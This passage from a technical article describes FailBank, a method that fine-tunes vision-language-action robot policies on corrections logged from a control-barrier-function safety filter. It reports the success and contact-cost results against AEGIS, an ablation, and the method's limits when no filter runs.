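In the first stage, the VLA controls the simulated robot by itself. A CBF filter with exact knowledge of the scene calculates a correction at every step, but the robot never carries it out, so the data remain representative of the policy's own behaviour. When Cui and colleagues let the filter intervene in 46 matched episodes, it rescued 5 failures but turned 8 successes into failures. The filter therefore caused 8 of the 9 failures in the resulting data, and a policy trained on them would have learned from failures that it didn't produce on its own.

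The second stage selects and weights the recorded steps. A correction gets more weight if the rest of the episode was safe and made progress, and less if the filter kept intervening. The method also keeps actions from successful episodes that needed no correction, called "quiet anchors", to help the policy retain what it already does well. The third stage adds the selected steps to those from earlier rounds.

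In the last stage, FailBank trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original network unchanged. It accepts the new version only if that version still predicts held-out actions about as well as the original and its first actions stay close to the original's. The robot then works from ordinary camera images and its own joint readings, without a filter or depth measurements.

Cui and colleagues collected training data only on the level 1 mango task and tested the result on all ten tasks, with both π0.5 and π0.

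| | Success: alone / AEGIS / FailBank | Mean cost: alone / AEGIS / FailBank |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66.0% / 49.1% / 74.5% | 47.76 / 29.01 / 30.76 |
| π0 | 47.5% / 44.9% / 54.4% | 10.62 / 6.27 / 8.09 |

FailBank improved success and cost compared with the original policies, and it kept the onion task at 83% success. Some of the learning carried over to new situations. On the four level 1 tasks without training data, π0.5's mean success rose from 82.5% to 88.7%, and on level 2 it rose from 50.5% to 59.4%.

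An ablation on the level 1 onion task suggests that most of the improvement came from the corrections. Training on them alone raised success from 65% to 89% and reduced the cost from 38.61 to 20.88. Adding the quiet anchors left success at 89% and lowered the cost to 16.52. More data didn't always help. Over five rounds of collection and training, success peaked in the second and cost was lowest in the third, and both then fluctuated.

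The comparison with AEGIS favours FailBank in one respect, because FailBank learned from a filter with exact positions, while AEGIS had to find its obstacles with a vision-language model. Some of the 25-point difference in success with π0.5 could come from AEGIS's perception errors. Running AEGIS with exact positions on the same ten tasks would separate the effect of these errors from that of other differences between the methods.

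### What remains safe without the filter

FailBank's policy has learned to avoid some contacts, but nothing enforces a barrier condition at runtime. FailBank's average cost was slightly higher than AEGIS's with both VLAs, and Cui and colleagues say their comparison doesn't show that FailBank is safer.

Contact also increased on some tasks, which the averages don't show. With π0 on the level 2 tomato task, the cost rose from 3.61 to 6.93, while success rose from 51% to 79%. A robot that gets further with its task may have more opportunities to touch something. On the level 2 lemon task, the trained π0.5 still had a mean cost of 110 and never succeeded. The benefits also did not extend to the benchmark's tasks with moving obstacles.

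FailBank, like SafeVLA's training, makes unsafe actions less common but doesn't bound any single action. It also lacks SafeVLA's target for the average level of unsafe behavior, because its acceptance test measures how far the policy has changed, not how often the robot touches things.

An engineer could keep a filter running after training. A policy that has learned to go around the bottles should need fewer corrections, so the filter would push it into unfamiliar states less often. The filter would still have to identify the right objects and leave enough room to grasp the target, because training the policy can't fix the filter's errors about obstacles at runtime.
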